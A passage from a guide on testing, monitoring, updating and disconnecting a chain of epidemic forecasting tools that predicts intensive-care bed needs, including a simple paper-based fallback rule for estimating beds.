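or a few more, since the formula is approximate for small groups. The Ebola exercise in The Hague had 24 participants, so a trial of this size is realistic. It needs two scenarios of equal difficulty, however, and a director who catches an error in the first half will be more suspicious in the second.

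Participants' suspicion is a problem in every version of the trial. If three forecasts in ten are wrong, participants soon learn to check, whereas in real life they might see one error in 50 forecasts. At that rate, each group would need to see 4,650 forecasts to produce 93 judgments of wrong ones. A compromise is to show each person a run of correct forecasts first, as the researchers did with the radiologists, and plant the errors late. Both groups will probably still accept fewer wrong forecasts than they would in real life, so the difference between their acceptance rates is more informative than either rate.

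If no single region can find 22 suitable people, several could use the same scenario, planted errors and scoring, and pool their results. They would have to agree on all of this before the first trial.

### Checks while the link is in use

A link that passed every test can still fail when a hospital changes its reporting software. A program outside the message broker should raise an alarm when a forecast is late, because a broken broker can't report its own failure. FACS can also send a "still running" message every hour, so that nobody mistakes a crash for a lack of news.

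Forecasts that fall outside the preset limits for plausible values are stopped for a person to review, and someone should count how many are stopped. If staff widen the limits during a surge to get through the work, the wider limits should expire after a few days, because otherwise they will probably stay in place for years.

The most important check is to compare forecasts with outcomes. The region has to store each forecast as issued, because people who reconstruct one from memory or rerun it with better data will make it look more accurate than it was. Every week, an analyst compares the stored forecasts with the beds actually in use. If the 90% intervals are right and misses are independent, three or more misses in eight weeks would happen only about 4% of the time, so three misses are a reasonable trigger for a review. A fair comparison also accounts for measures that the government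 took after the forecast.

This check is slow for long-range forecasts. Nobody can score a three-week forecast until three weeks have passed, so a fault that begins today might not produce its third miss until well over a month later. Checking the one-week forecasts from the same run gives an earlier warning, and so does comparing FACS's predicted arrivals with actual arrivals, because errors in arrivals appear before the beds fill up.

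The region should also monitor how people use the forecasts. Suppose the log shows that the duty officer approved 200 forecasts in a row, usually within ten seconds. This could mean that all of them were fine or that she has stopped reading them. Planting an error in a forecast during the next exercise would help show whether she still reads them.

### Revalidation after an update

An improvement to one tool can make the chain's forecasts worse. The region in the earlier example needs 68 beds for 2 arrivals a day. If FACS predicts 2.4 arrivals instead of 2, someone might set CHARM's average stay to 28 days instead of 34 to make the bed forecasts match the number needed. The chain then predicts 2.4 × 28, or about 67 beds. If the FACS team later corrects its model to predict 2 arrivals, every test of FACS alone will show an improvement, but the bed forecast will fall to 56, 12 too few.

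After any update, the teams should repeat the tests with faulty messages and the replay of past waves on the whole chain. They should then run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, with only the old one feeding the map. They should do the same when the length of stay or the definition of "admission" changes. If a tool uses a supplier's language model, the contract should prevent the supplier from changing the version without notice.

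During an epidemic, a region may not have a few weeks for a side-by-side comparison before it needs the new version. If FACS needs an urgent correction for a new variant, the teams could send the faulty messages, replay the last month and put the new version into use the same day. An epidemiologist would then approve each forecast until the comparison is complete.

### Cutting the link and working without it

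Someone on duty at every hour needs the authority to cut the link without asking anyone. Leaving a faulty forecast on the map while the duty officer seeks approval will often do more harm than losing a good one for a few hours. The FACS and CHARM teams should have the same authority, since they may learn of a fault first. Whoever cuts the link should tell everyone on the register of tools and people that use the forecast.

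Cutting a link should affect as little else as possible. An officer who doubts the FACS forecast should be able to stop it without shutting down a broker that also carries hospital alerts. The map should then show the last trusted bed forecast with its date and a note that the link is off. In a flash flood, an hour-old forecast may be dangerous, so it is better to remove the forecast and show the gauge readings.

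Reconnecting a tool should be harder than disconnecting it, and a second person should first confirm that the team has found and fixed the cause of the fault. The team also has to delete old messages, because a broker that stores them may deliver the faulty forecasts as soon as CHARM is reconnected.

Staff then need some other way to estimate beds, preferably one that fits on a sheet of paper. With CHARM's example lengths of stay, a rough rule for three weeks ahead is

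beds needed ≈ 0.43 × patients in intensive care today + 19 × expected arrivals per day

For 68 patients today and 2 arrivals a day, the rule gives 29 + 38 = 67, one fewer than the full calculation. It assumes arrivals have been steady for a long time. After a sudden surge, most patients are new, so up to about three-quarters of them will still be there in three weeks, instead of 43%. A region should calculate both shares from its own patients' stays.

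A rule won't help in a night-time emergency if nobody has used it since the training course. Once a month, the region could switch off the display for an hour, leave the link running, and have the duty officer estimate the beds from the ward reports. She would record how long it took and how much her estimate differed from the chain's. Practising on a quiet day would also let her find out before an emergency if she can't locate the ward reports or if the password for them has expired.
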